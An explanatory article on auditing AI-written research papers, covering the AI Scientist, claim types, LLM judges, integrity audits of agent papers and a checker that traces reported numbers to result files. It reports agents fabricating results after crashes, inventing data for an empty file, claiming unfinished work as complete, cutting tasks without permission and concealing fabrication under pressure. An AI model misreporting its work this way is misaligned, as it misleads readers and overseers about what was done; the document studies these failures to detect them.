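# Checking whether the conclusions of AI-generated research papers follow from their experiments

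## How AI systems produce research papers, and what a conclusion needs for support

Since 2024, AI systems have been able to run experiments and write complete research papers about them. Such a system, called a *research agent*, consists of a language model that plans, runs code and writes over many steps, and the software that runs the model. Most of the published systems work on machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program and needs no laboratory. Their papers look much like others in the field, but it is less obvious whether the conclusions follow from the experiments. To check, a reader has the paper and sometimes the *artifacts*, which are the code, logs, result files and action records that the agent left behind.

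AI systems produce enough papers to make this a practical concern. According to *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), the first such system wrote papers for about $10 to $15 each in 2024, and a later one, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours of continuous running.

### From idea to manuscript

The best-documented system is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with academic partners in Oxford and Vancouver. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a first version that needs a starting template, which is a short working program such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. A large language model proposes changes to the program, each with an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system drops ideas that look too close to papers it finds through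 the search engine Semantic Scholar. A coding assistant then edits and runs the program in up to five rounds, and tries up to four times to repair a run that crashes. After each round, the system writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal and uses them to plan the next round. When the experiments are finished, it draws figures and uses them and the notes to fill in a blank conference template section by section. An *automated reviewer*, a system that reads a manuscript and writes a referee report, then scores the paper.

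Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed the template in the second version. The model writes its own program from scratch, and the system runs a tree search over many variants of it instead of following a single sequence of experiments. The search has four stages: a working prototype, tuning of settings such as the learning rate, the main experiments, and *ablations*, which remove one component at a time to see how much it contributed. When a stage ends, a language model compares the variants and picks one as the starting point for the next. The system repeats the chosen experiments with different random seeds to get a mean and standard deviation.

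| Stage | What the system does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Proposes a hypothesis and a plan, searches the literature | A file with the hypothesis and the planned experiments |
| Code and runs | Writes programs and executes them | Scripts, error messages, running times, files of measured results |
| Selection | Compares variants and keeps one | The tree of variants, each with its scores and status |
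| Figures | Plots the saved results | Plotting scripts, images, a vision model's comments on them |
| Manuscript | Writes and revises the text | The source text, the bibliography and the finished PDF |

A reader of the PDF has only part of the last row. The other rows matter because each stage builds on the output of the one before. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *ScientistOne* that a misread result can carry through to a paper that seems coherent because every section repeats the same mistake. Selection is the easiest stage to overlook. By the time the writing starts, a language model has chosen among variants several times, partly on their scores, and the manuscript need not mention the ones it rejected.

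### The paper that passed peer review

Yamada and colleagues also tested the second version with human reviewers. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three of its papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop for negative results at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. People chose three of about forty ideas, had the system run each one several times and submitted the best manuscript for each, unedited. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which. Two of the three papers did not meet the standard for acceptance. The third scored 6, 7 and 6 out of ten, above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as arranged beforehand.

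Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that the organisers never carried out a meta-review, when they could still have rejected the paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues), published in *Nature* in March 2026, covers both versions. It reports that the organisers thought the paper's acceptance very likely, and that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

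Reviewers also accepted three of four papers from Carl, an Autoscience Institute system that had varying amounts of human help, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. By September 2026, a purpose-built pipeline was no longer necessary. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave off-the-shelf coding agents a short statement of scope and no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs, mostly theoretical, than the researchers could review in months.

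The 2025 workshop paper remains the most useful case for the present question, because its makers published the reviews next to their own examination of the code. The paper asked whether a penalty on large changes between a network's successive internal states helps the network to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The answer was no. The reviewers liked the clear negative result. They asked for more intuition about why the penalty should work, for other network architectures and for tasks beyond synthetic arithmetic. (The idea file had in fact planned tests on machine translation and other established datasets, which a reader of the manuscript could not know.)

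When Yamada and colleagues read the code, they also found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training set and the test set. With that much overlap, a high test score can come partly from memory, but the paper's conclusion was about generalisation. They also found the description of the penalty misleading. The code applied it to the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for the input symbols, while a reader would probably take it to act on the network's hidden states. One of the two published reviews makes this mistake in its summary and gives the paper a 7, so the reviewer was judging a method that the agent had not run.

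Some of the errors could be found without reading the code. In one figure, a model with an attention mechanism clearly beat the plain model, which contradicted the text, and one caption misread a loss curve. Neither published review mentions these errors. It would be unfair to fault the reviewers much for this, since workshop reviewing is light and one of the two declared low confidence. Still, the reviewers assessed how interesting the question was, how clear the account was, and how broad the tests were. How well the account matched the work became clear only when people opened the code.

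### Four types of claim and three questions

A *claim* is one checkable statement in a paper. A single sentence can contain several claims, as in this invented example from the abstract of an AI-written paper: "our method raises accuracy from 81.2% to 83.0% because of component X". Meng and colleagues sort claims into four types by the support each needs.

- A citation claim credits something to earlier work. If the 81.2% comes from a published baseline, the cited paper has to exist and has to contain that figure.
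- A numerical claim, such as the 83.0%, has to lead back to a recorded output, for example a line in an execution log.
- A methodological claim describes what the researchers did. "Our method" contains a component X, so the code has to contain it too, working as the paper describes.
- A conclusion claim, here "raises" and "because of", has to follow from the other claims by reasoning that a reader can verify.

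The last type covers a wide range. Meng and colleagues give the example of a method that outperforms a baseline by 5%, which a reader can check by subtraction if both numbers are correct. Saying that the improvement happened "because of component X" is a causal claim, which no log file contains. Their own audit of finished papers, part of a framework called Chain-of-Evidence, checks scores, breaches of the task's rules, references and method descriptions, but not conclusions.

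It helps to ask separately whether the agent did the work as described, whether the numbers are right, and whether the conclusion follows. A paper can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Lu and colleagues documented such a case in 2024, when they went through one of their system's papers line by line. The paper proposed a diffusion model (a model that generates data by removing noise step by step) with one branch for global structure and one for local detail.

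The main results matched the logs exactly, down to the rounding, so the paper would have passed a check of its main table against the logs. But parts of the description were wrong. The agent had no way of knowing the processor type, and the manuscript named the wrong one. A layer meant to enlarge the input to the local branch did not do so, because the code used only two of its four outputs. The interpretation was worse. On one dataset the error measure rose from 0.090 to 0.093, and the manuscript called this a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better. The method did help on other datasets, but Lu and colleagues doubted the paper's explanation. They thought the network might be acting as a mixture of experts, in which subnetworks learn to divide the work.

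### Five questions for one sentence

The invented sentence can be broken down in the same way. The first question is whether 83.0 is in the logs. A stored value of 0.8297 would count, since it is 83.0 as a percentage rounded to one decimal place. If no run produced such a value, the number is a *fabrication*, a result that the agent reported without obtaining it. If the logs are gone, nobody can check, and the claim is *unverifiable*.

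Even when a checker finds the reported number, it may come from a different result than the one the paper describes. The 83.0 might be the score of a larger network that the agent also tried, or a score on the validation data, which the agent used for tuning, reported as a score on the test data. Reporting a real number as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run is called *misattribution*. To rule it out, a checker needs the number's *provenance*, the record of which run, file and computation it came from.

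The code may also differ from the method described in the paper. Component X may be missing, switched off, or, like the enlarging layer above, present but without the effect that the paper attributes to it. In these cases, the numbers can be genuine but come from a method that the paper does not describe.

The 83.0 may be the best of many runs. If repeated runs of one program have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the program's average. Most of the 1.8-point gain over a single baseline run could then come from reporting only the best result. The word "raises" would be doubtful even though every number was in the logs and the code matched the text.

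The usual evidence for the remaining part of the claim, "because of component X", is an ablation, which means training the same system without X, tuning it equally hard, repeating with several seeds and checking whether the gain disappears. But if X adds parameters, the gain may come from the network's larger size, so the fair comparison is with an equally large network that lacks X. Lu and colleagues suspected this problem in another of their system's papers, where a new "style adapter" produced strong results, possibly just by making the model bigger. They also noted that the system could run only a few experiments per idea, which made it hard to control for size or computing time. An *overreach* is a conclusion that is broader, more certain or more causal than accurate results allow. A checker can identify one only by working out which experiments the conclusion needed and whether the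 agent ran them.

### Checks that need only the paper

Automatic checking of published numbers is older than AI-written papers, and the best-known tools come from psychology. One of them, statcheck, recomputes p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. For common tests, it can be calculated from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which papers usually print. Statcheck extracts all three numbers from the text and checks whether the printed p-value matches the recomputed one, allowing for rounding. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran it on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers that used such tests had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic and degrees of freedom, and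 one in eight had an error that may have changed whether a result counted as significant. In a validation sample, statcheck detected 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand, and it mostly missed those in tables or in unusual formats.

The GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, checks whether a reported average is possible given the number of people in the sample. If 25 people each answer with a whole number, the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. In *The GRIM Test*, Nick Brown and James Heathers examined 260 psychology articles. They could apply the test to 71 of them, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible average.

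Both tools compare a paper's numbers only with each other. Applying the GRIM idea to the invented example would mean checking whether 81.2% and 83.0% are possible scores for the size of the test set. They are possible with 500 items, as 406 and 415 correct answers, but not with 40. An agent that made up both scores could easily choose possible ones, so to catch this a checker has to compare the paper with the artifacts.

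### How to measure a checker

Comparing a method section with code, or a conclusion with a table, takes judgement. Researchers often give this job to an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades a paper or claim against written criteria. Judges make mistakes, so researchers check whether they agree with human experts or find errors that the researchers have planted.

Suppose a judge examines 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong. It flags 25 claims as wrong, and 15 of those are. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, here 15 of 25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of the wrong claims that it flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Low precision wastes the time of people who follow up the flags, while a judge with low recall misses many of the errors.

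Raw agreement is a poor third measure. In this example the judge and the truth agree on 85 claims out of 100 (15 rightly flagged and 70 rightly passed), but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 80. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement p_o and the agreement p_e that would arise by chance if both sides gave their verdicts independently at their usual rates:

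κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance agreement here is 0.25 × 0.20 for the flagged claims plus 0.75 × 0.80 for the others, or 0.65. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35, or about 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, even though it agrees on 80% of the claims.

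## How often AI-written papers misdescribe the work behind them

The makers of the AI Scientist found the errors described so far by going through a few of their own system's papers. Estimating how common such errors are requires auditing whole batches of papers, including the unremarkable ones. Outside researchers began doing this in 2025 with very small samples, and by October 2026 one team had audited 135 papers from nine agents.

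### Two small audits from 2025

For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) installed the first version of the AI Scientist and gave it a template for a simple film-recommendation program. The goal was to reduce the program's energy use. The system worked on twelve ideas, ten of its own and two from the team. Five never ran because the system could not fix its own coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

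One of the supplied ideas was e-fold cross-validation. Researchers often estimate a model's performance by splitting the data into a fixed number of parts and testing on each in turn. The e-fold variant tries to use fewer parts. The system planned to compare two, three, four and five parts, but its code always used two and never re-ran the standard method. Its results showed the variant performing better than the standard method, which Beel and colleagues point out is impossible because the variant can save energy but not improve performance. In another manuscript, the system drew a conclusion that its numbers hardly support, though they may well be right. It presented an algorithm as energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up.

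Seven manuscripts from one template and one small dataset are too few to estimate how often AI-written papers misdescribe the work behind them. The test also used GPT-4o, a language model from May 2024.

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops. Later papers often repeat its finding that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. That figure comes from ten tasks, all carried out by one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data.

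An LLM judge that could read the code and the logs counted these eight cases. The human reviewers mostly read only the papers and caught fewer, usually because a result made no sense. One reviewer noticed a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should score near 0.5. Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause in the execution logs. Often the agent had run into a crash or a missing software package, generated plausible results instead, and carried on, even when it had been explicitly instructed not to fabricate results. The team also compared its judge with ten human experts, but only on how they scored qualities such as clarity and soundness, so that comparison does not confirm the count of eight.

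### Fifteen research directions, nine agents

The audit of 135 papers comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. Some involve developing a better method, such as one that reconstructs a function from fewer measurements. About half are more open-ended, such as finding out how much hardware noise makes a quantum algorithm's output fail.

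Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification that stated every condition in advance, including the rule that numbers in the agent's paper must trace to an entry in the logs. Agents could search the internet and had no time limit. For the heaviest tasks, they had a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it assess its own work, for up to five rounds. After the last round, it submitted its paper, code and logs.

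With the scientists, Lee and colleagues turned the specification into lists of criteria, which an LLM judge applied to each submission. The criteria belong to three conditions:

- *Integrity* means that the submission is free of fabrication and of claims that nobody can verify. The judge compares the paper with the code and the logs.
- *Completeness* means that the submission contains everything the specification asked for, such as a separate training log for each random seed.
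- *Sufficiency* means that the work reaches the standard of success that the scientist set.

A paper meets a condition under strict grading if it passes all of that condition's criteria, and under more lenient grading if it passes at least 90% of them. The judge graded each paper four times, and a paper passed a criterion if at least three of the four verdicts were passes.

None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity condition. The table gives the results for each agent's 15 papers. The last two columns use the 90% threshold, because under strict grading only one paper (from GPT-6 Astra) was complete and none was sufficient.

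| Agent | Integrity criteria passed | Papers with integrity, strict | Papers with integrity, 90% | Complete, 90% | Sufficient, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
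| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for sufficiency is a different kind of result from the 114 integrity failures. If a scientist asks for a method that needs half as much data as the old one, and an agent tries, fails and reports the failure accurately, its paper is honest but insufficient. Only the integrity columns show whether papers match the work behind them.

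Most of the models ran in their own company's agent software, so the table compares combinations of model and software. Still, the differences are large, including between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of the integrity criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%.

### How the all-criteria rule shapes the rate

Under the strict rule, a paper can meet most of its criteria and still fail, so the 84% failure rate doesn't mean that nearly everything in these papers was wrong. The effect of the rule depends on the number of criteria. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed all 540 gradings and counted 2,376 integrity criteria across the 135 papers, or about 18 per paper. If a paper has a 95% chance of passing each criterion, and the criteria are independent, it has about a 40% chance (0.95¹⁸) of passing all 18.

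In practice, errors cluster in some papers, so more papers have none than the formula predicts. For GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 88.7%, the formula predicts that about 12% of its papers would pass, but 40% did.

With 18 criteria, the 90% threshold allows only one failure. Using it instead of the strict rule raises the number of papers that meet the integrity condition from 21 to 31, and all ten additional papers come from the three leading agents. The other six agents missed a third or more of the integrity criteria on average, so no threshold near 90% would help them.

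The 84% failure rate is therefore an average over two very different groups. Of the 45 papers written by the three leading agents, 24 failed, while all 90 papers by the other six agents did. A different choice of agents would have produced a different overall rate. The rate for the agent that wrote a particular paper is more useful to someone deciding how far to trust that paper.

### What the papers got wrong

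Lee and colleagues sorted the recorded violations into seven categories, and one paper can fall into several. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent reported work as complete when it was not. In 23 papers the agent had used held-out data during development, 21 contained misleading comparisons or conclusions, and 15 misreported the results of a baseline. Only two presented numbers typed into the program (hard-coded results) as if the program had computed them.

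Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same pattern in the individual criteria. Criteria on whether the paper matches the code failed 52% of the time, those on whether numbers trace to a recorded output 38%, those on claims about what the agent had executed 26%, and those on hard-coded values 1%. The judge recorded failures for selective reporting only 5% of the time, but omissions are harder to see in the files than mismatches.

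Some of the errors are small. One paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Other errors matter more. One paper described a term of its model that the final simulation never applied, and another said that all conditions had followed an identical schedule when the records showed different ones.

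Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers "not honest", which seems too strong for some of them. The phrase suggests intent, which a mismatch between two files cannot establish, and the strict rule treats a missing tenth seed like a missing experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think the typical agent did the work, recorded it and then described it wrongly, and their labels for individual numbers also suggest this. But 68 papers, half of the total, still contain false claims of completed work, and their readers will believe in experiments or checks that never took place.

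Little of this directly shows whether the conclusions follow from the experiments. The integrity criteria are mostly about whether numbers and descriptions match the files, and the only category that mentions conclusions contains 21 papers. Under the separate criteria for success, the judge found the analysis or explanation inadequate in 104 papers, but this could mean that an explanation was missing rather than wrong. A paper that fails on integrity may also still reach the right conclusion, for example if it misreports the number of epochs but is right about which method is better.

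### Agents that check their own work

The agents had several chances to find these errors, since each restart began with a review of the workspace. In one case, Claude Fable 5 had planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings of a parameter, 6 and 7, but the script that launched the experiments included these families only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a program to check that all runs had finished, and this program took its list of expected runs from the launch script. It therefore reported "41/41" complete even though the four experiments at setting 6 had not been run, and the agent kept relying on this result in later reviews.

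The checker did the arithmetic correctly but compared the runs with the wrong document. Comparing them with the original plan would have exposed the gap at once. A log showing 41 of 41 runs complete would probably have reassured a human reader.

Lee and colleagues read the action records of 64 randomly chosen submissions. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently: it either took a narrow check as proof that it had met a broad requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote the paper anyway. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol saw that its new method did worse than the baseline on the full dataset and on all three additional materials. After considerable effort to improve the method, it based the paper on these results. Going ahead despite a missed requirement is a weakness in a researcher, but it need not make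 the paper inaccurate. In 21 submissions, the agent reduced the task without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments.

Papers that took longer to produce were not better. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 1.3 hours per paper and DeepSeek V4 Pro took 19.5. Across all papers, longer runs had lower integrity scores, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this association disappeared after accounting for the agent and the task. The weaker agents were often also slower, so the overall association is not good evidence that long runs cause errors, for example by leaving messier records.

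### A second judge

A single language model, GPT-6 Astra, gave all these verdicts, and it also ranked first among the agents. Earlier research has found that language models can recognise their own output and tend to prefer it, so GPT-6 Astra's lead needs some independent support.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human experts. They gave the original authors three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their papers and split the experts' answers into separate criticisms. The judge's assessments matched all 41 of the experts' points on whether a paper had met the goal of the research direction. The experts also raised 133 major weaknesses as reviewers. The criteria covered 94% of these, and the judge's assessments matched the experts' on 83% of the covered weaknesses.

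This comparison supports the integrity verdicts less strongly than it appears to. The experts judged whether the papers succeeded as science, while the integrity verdicts depend on code and logs. Because the comparison starts from criticisms, it measures something like the judge's recall and gives little information about its precision. None of the papers compared came from GPT-6 Astra.

The judge's four gradings of each paper were fairly consistent, leading to different integrity verdicts for only 11 of the 135 papers. But the judge could have made the same mistake all four times, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. They took three or four papers from each agent and deliberately included some that had passed.

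The second judge passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity, while the official judge passed 6. The second judge passed seven papers that the official judge had failed, and failed one that the official judge had passed. They agreed on the other 22, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.39, a modest level of agreement for two judges using the same written criteria and the same files.

The judges disagreed less about the order of the agents. Both found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's and the most in those by the three open-weight models (DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM). The second judge is a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, so favouritism by the official judge is unlikely to explain all of OpenAI's lead. A program that traces numbers to result files without a language model also put the two OpenAI agents first. Compared with the official judge, the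 second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which include its own model, but the difference could be chance in a sample this small.

| Agents from | Papers graded | Criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Criteria failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Nobody has settled which judge was right about the disputed papers. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so their disagreement may not be due to the models alone. The second judge reversed 7 of the 24 failures in the sample. If it reversed the same share of all 114, a rough estimate is that 80 of the 135 papers would still fail. Most of the papers therefore probably contain at least one real mismatch, but the exact count of 114 comes from one judge applying one rule.

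### When the task cannot be done honestly

The logs that Chen and colleagues read suggest that an agent may report work it never did because an experiment failed and it still had a paper to deliver. To test this, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, built 33 tasks that each contain an obstacle to any honest result, such as a data file with column headings and no data. The right response is to stop and explain why.

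The researchers ran seven models from an older generation than those in *Into the Unknown*, in a simple agent with no extra safeguards. They classed 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%) as explicit misconduct. The 34.2% in the paper's abstract also includes runs with poor methodology but no misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one case of misconduct in 33 tasks, and Kimi 2.5 Pro had twelve. The researchers labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how well their labels agreed.

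In one run, Claude received an empty file of sensor readings. It reported loading 2,400 rows, named four machines that did not exist and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. In another task, a retailer had set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so a simple correlation could not show that advertising drove sales. Gemini noted this problem in a code comment but still ran a standard regression and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%. Of the 21 runs on tasks with this kind of causal trap, 4 involved misconduct and about half had some problem. No model peeked at test data or reported only its favourable metrics, even in tasks that made it tempting to do so.

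In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the 34.2% with the results of Beel and colleagues and see the same failure in both, with AI systems putting the completion of a plausible paper ahead of making sure that its conclusions follow. The comparison makes sense as an account of how the failure happens, but the 34.2% doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary research, where most tasks are not traps.

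The most informative part of the benchmark is an experiment on how pressure in the prompt affects agents. In the main runs, the prompt included a statement that nobody would answer questions and an instruction not to give up because of errors, missing data or uncertainty. Yang and colleagues repeated the three missing-data tasks with and without these passages, 63 runs each way. Agents made up data about equally often, in 36 runs with the passages and 35 without, but they concealed it in 13 of the 36 and only 2 of the 35.

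The abstract states that all seven models generated synthetic data in such tasks. The behavior was common, but the run-by-run results don't support the claim that every model did it, because GPT-5.2 did so in none of its 18 repeated runs.

Admitting the substitution does not always correct the report. Yang and colleagues found that agents often mentioned a problem in the limitations section but left the main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged. A check that only looks for a disclosure would pass such a report, even though its conclusions rest on data the agent made up.

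## Tracing reported numbers to the experiments that produced them

A program can check a paper's numbers more easily than the rest of it, because agents usually save their results in machine-readable files. The obvious method, searching the files for each reported number and accepting it if it turns up, missed most unsupported numbers in a test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues. On papers from the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, it accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that human readers had judged unsupported.

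A reported number can match a value in an agent's folder without coming from the experiment the paper describes. The folder can hold thousands of numbers, so a short decimal often matches one of them by accident. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this by shifting each of 1,351 reported numbers by seven units in its last decimal place, which made it wrong. About 88% of the shifted values still matched something in the files. The reported number may also be a genuine result of a different experiment.

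Some research agents use a narrower version of this search as a safeguard. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a list of every value its experiments produced and rejects a draft if the abstract or results section contains a number not on the list. The system compares each number only with values from the same experimental condition, which should prevent many accidental matches. But the list contains each condition's mean, standard deviation and single-seed results, so a draft that reported one seed's score as the average could apparently still pass.

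### Where the unsupported numbers came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. For each one, the annotator saw the sentence or table cell and the three closest matches in the agent's files, and could open other files too. There were four labels:

- *Traceable* (158 numbers): a file gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes.
- *Wrong source* (47): the value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic.
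- *Not found* (6): nothing in the available files supports the value.
- *Not a claim* (45): the number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or the program extracted it by mistake.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else. The team deliberately sampled many numbers that its own checker had approved. After weighting to correct for this, the share of unsupported numbers that came from the wrong source is 81%.

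| Pattern | What the paper reports | Where the value occurs in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A relative error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different ablation run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the unconstrained baseline |
| Wrong aggregation | A mean relative error over three seeds | One seed's value, or the absolute error |
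| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control that uses raw input | The error of a different variant, with a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | An overhead multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum circuit | A timer that recorded 1.57 seconds |
| Setting, not result | An encoder result of 0.1000 | A value in a training configuration |

Some misreported numbers affect a paper's conclusions more than others. If a paper reports the error from one seed as the mean of three, the figure may be only slightly off. But a paper that reports the baseline's fidelity as the new method's has no evidence for its comparison of the two.

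The matches with unrelated lines also suggest that the true share due to misattribution may be somewhat below 81%. An agent is unlikely to have copied its overhead multiplier of 1.57 from a timer. More probably, it got the number elsewhere or invented it, and the timer happened to show the same digits. Almost nine in ten shifted values match something by chance, so an invented number usually would too, and an annotator could then label it "wrong source". But Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention only a few matches with unrelated lines, so misattribution probably does explain most of the 47 cases.

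Some of the six numbers labelled "not found" come from earlier literature, and others look like quantities the agent calculated while writing and never saved, so they are not proof of fabrication either.

The labels are fairly reliable. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 94%, a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Both figures include four labels that the first annotator revised because they broke the team's written rules; before the revisions, kappa was 0.75. Both annotators belong to the research team. The first annotator also relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels and gave the same label to 15. All five changes were towards "wrong source", so the annotator may have been too generous to the papers the first time.

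### How the checker looks for a source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker to find misattributed numbers. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around the same value in the files. It uses no language model and always gives the same answer for the same files.

The program reads the paper's LaTeX source and collects every number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent. It skips other whole numbers, since most are counts or years, so it cannot catch a paper that reports 400 training epochs instead of 320. The evaluation also leaves out numbers with only one significant digit. For context, the program stores the surrounding 160 characters for each number in running text, and the row label, column header and caption for each number in a table.

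**Indexing the results.** Next, the program lists every number in the result files and logs, along with its context. In a structured file, the context is the file path and the chain of names that leads to the value. The program ignores code, notes and copies of the paper, because a number the agent wrote in its own prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it. It also marks bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows, and excludes it from later steps.

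**Matching the value.** A reported number v with d decimal places matches a file value u if u rounds to v:

|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

Here λ is 1, and for percentages the program also tries λ = 100, so the stored 0.8297 in the first section's invented example matches the reported 83.0%. Some checks are much looser. Meng and colleagues allow a relative difference of 5% when checking their own system's papers, so if the citation pointed to the wrong log line, their check would accept the baseline's 81.2% in place of 83.0%.

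**Scoring the context.** Let C be the set of content words around the claim and E the set of words attached to a matching entry in the files. The score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the shared words. The denominator lowers the score of long, generic contexts, which share words with almost any claim. Suppose the claim has ten words and the entry has five. If they share three words, the union contains twelve and the score is 3 / (√12 × √10), or about 0.27. If they share only one, the score is about 0.08. The claim's overall score S is the highest score of any matching entry.

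**Trying decoys.** In a file full of similar results, a wrong value can also land on an entry with fitting words. The program therefore repeats the search with ten false values, or decoys, which differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, up or down. The context stays the same. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / 11

If no decoy does as well as the reported number, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. A single successful decoy raises it to 0.18.

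The program labels the number *certified* if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1, so a single successful decoy prevents certification. It labels the number *untraced* if its value has no match outside the bulk data. In all other cases the label is *unattributed*, meaning the value has a match there but the program could not tell whether it is the right one.

One of the labelled papers reports that a half-chain entropy "rises" to 0.8749 bits. The value matches two entries, and the better match is 0.87487, under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". That match scores 0.38, and no decoy scores as high, so the program certifies the number. The annotators also labelled it traceable.

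The other paper reports a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that works on raw sensor data. This value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a plain search accepts it. The best-scoring entry is the training setting in the last row of the table above, but its score of 0.11 is just under the threshold, so the program leaves the number unattributed. This is correct, as the annotators labelled the number "wrong source", but a slightly wordier configuration file could have raised the score above the threshold.

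### Precision, recall and what a missing certificate means

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed both thresholds before they labelled any numbers, so they could not tune them to the labels. They made one correction during labelling, after noticing that the program was treating rendered copies of the papers as evidence. Of the 85 labelled numbers that the program certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In the eight papers set aside for a final test, it was right about 27 of 29 numbers.

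Recall is much lower. In the final test, the checker certified 34% of the traceable numbers, after weighting, and 23% of all the numbers that were real claims. In a paper with 100 such numbers, about 66 would be traceable. The checker would certify about 23, one of them wrongly, and leave about 77 without a certificate, including about 44 that are traceable.

A reader who took "not certified" to mean "false" would therefore be wrong more than half the time. In the development papers, an even higher share of the uncertified numbers, 72%, was traceable.

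Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked at 37 traceable numbers that the checker had not certified. In 13 cases, the checker had found the right entry, but the entry's score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and most of its words described the others. In 6 cases, decoys matched equally well, as happens in a dense grid of similar results. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or an entry with a vague name. None of these causes bears on whether the agent reported the number honestly.

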